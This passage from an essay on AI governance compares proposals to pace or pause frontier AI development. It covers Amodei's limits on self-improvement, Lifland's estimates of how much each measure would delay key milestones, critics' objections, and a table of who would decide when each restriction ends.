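The adaptive speed limit discussed earlier can avoid some of these problems by letting development continue slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes something similar for AI, saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments.

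Amodei thinks researchers can learn much more from today's AI than from older systems, so he compares pausing in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His proposed legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The limits on self-improvement would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

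Each wait ends automatically, unlike a moratorium with exit conditions. But a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and if it could do so without a cap, the speed limit could become a halt in practice. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a new decision for each extension beyond a fixed maximum.

The short waits would also achieve little by themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far different measures would delay two milestones:

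| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days, if it continued throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of one model by six weeks. Lifland expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Even the longest of these delays is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

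Critics also object to companies setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's promise to stop is open to Karpf's objection, since the company itself would decide whether the evidence was bad enough. Amodei's legislative proposal would partly address this by letting the government block the training, internal use or release of unacceptably dangerous models.

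### Comparing the exits

On December 1, Lifland proposed a stronger alternative on behalf of the AI Futures Project. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

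| Proposal | What people would have to stop or delay | What would end the restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Progress in alignment, safeguards against misuse and a monitored project | A council led by the United States and China |
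| Sanders | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Nothing, in the case of superintelligence | Congress, by repealing the law |
| Hendrycks | The largest training runs | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei | Using new models to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days | Automatic, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Lifland | AI research and development | A deal with China, or the failure of talks | Mainly the American government |

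Unusually, Lifland's plan specifies what should happen if the world does not cooperate. A pause by the United States alone is also unlikely to become permanent, because China would catch up. The drafters of the international agreement estimated in 2025 that catching up would take China only about six months. But officials might disagree for a long time about whether talks had failed, as governments did over whaling inspections. A deadline for the talks would make it clearer when to lift the pause.

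If the talks succeeded, the length of the halt would depend on the deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. The draft agreement, which Lifland names as one possible deal, allows for a halt lasting decades. Its drafters acknowledge that the halt might instead end because leaders come to fear a secret project more than they fear building superintelligence themselves.

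### Building the brakes first

Governments can prepare for a halt without committing to one. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with a list of domestic measures that countries could later extend by agreement. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to copy or steal would be less advanced.

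The draft agreement also has a staged version, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. Its drafters argue against waiting too long, because AI chips become harder to track as they spread. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring than controlling large training runs. If governments act earlier, they may not need as powerful an enforcement agency, and a less powerful one would be easier to dismantle.

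Most of these preparations help governments stop AI development, not restart it. Negotiators could use the same period to choose evaluators whom rival countries trust. They could also test ways of protecting secrets, using systems that nobody considers dangerous. If they wait until a halt is in force, safe technology may be ready before they have a way to approve it.
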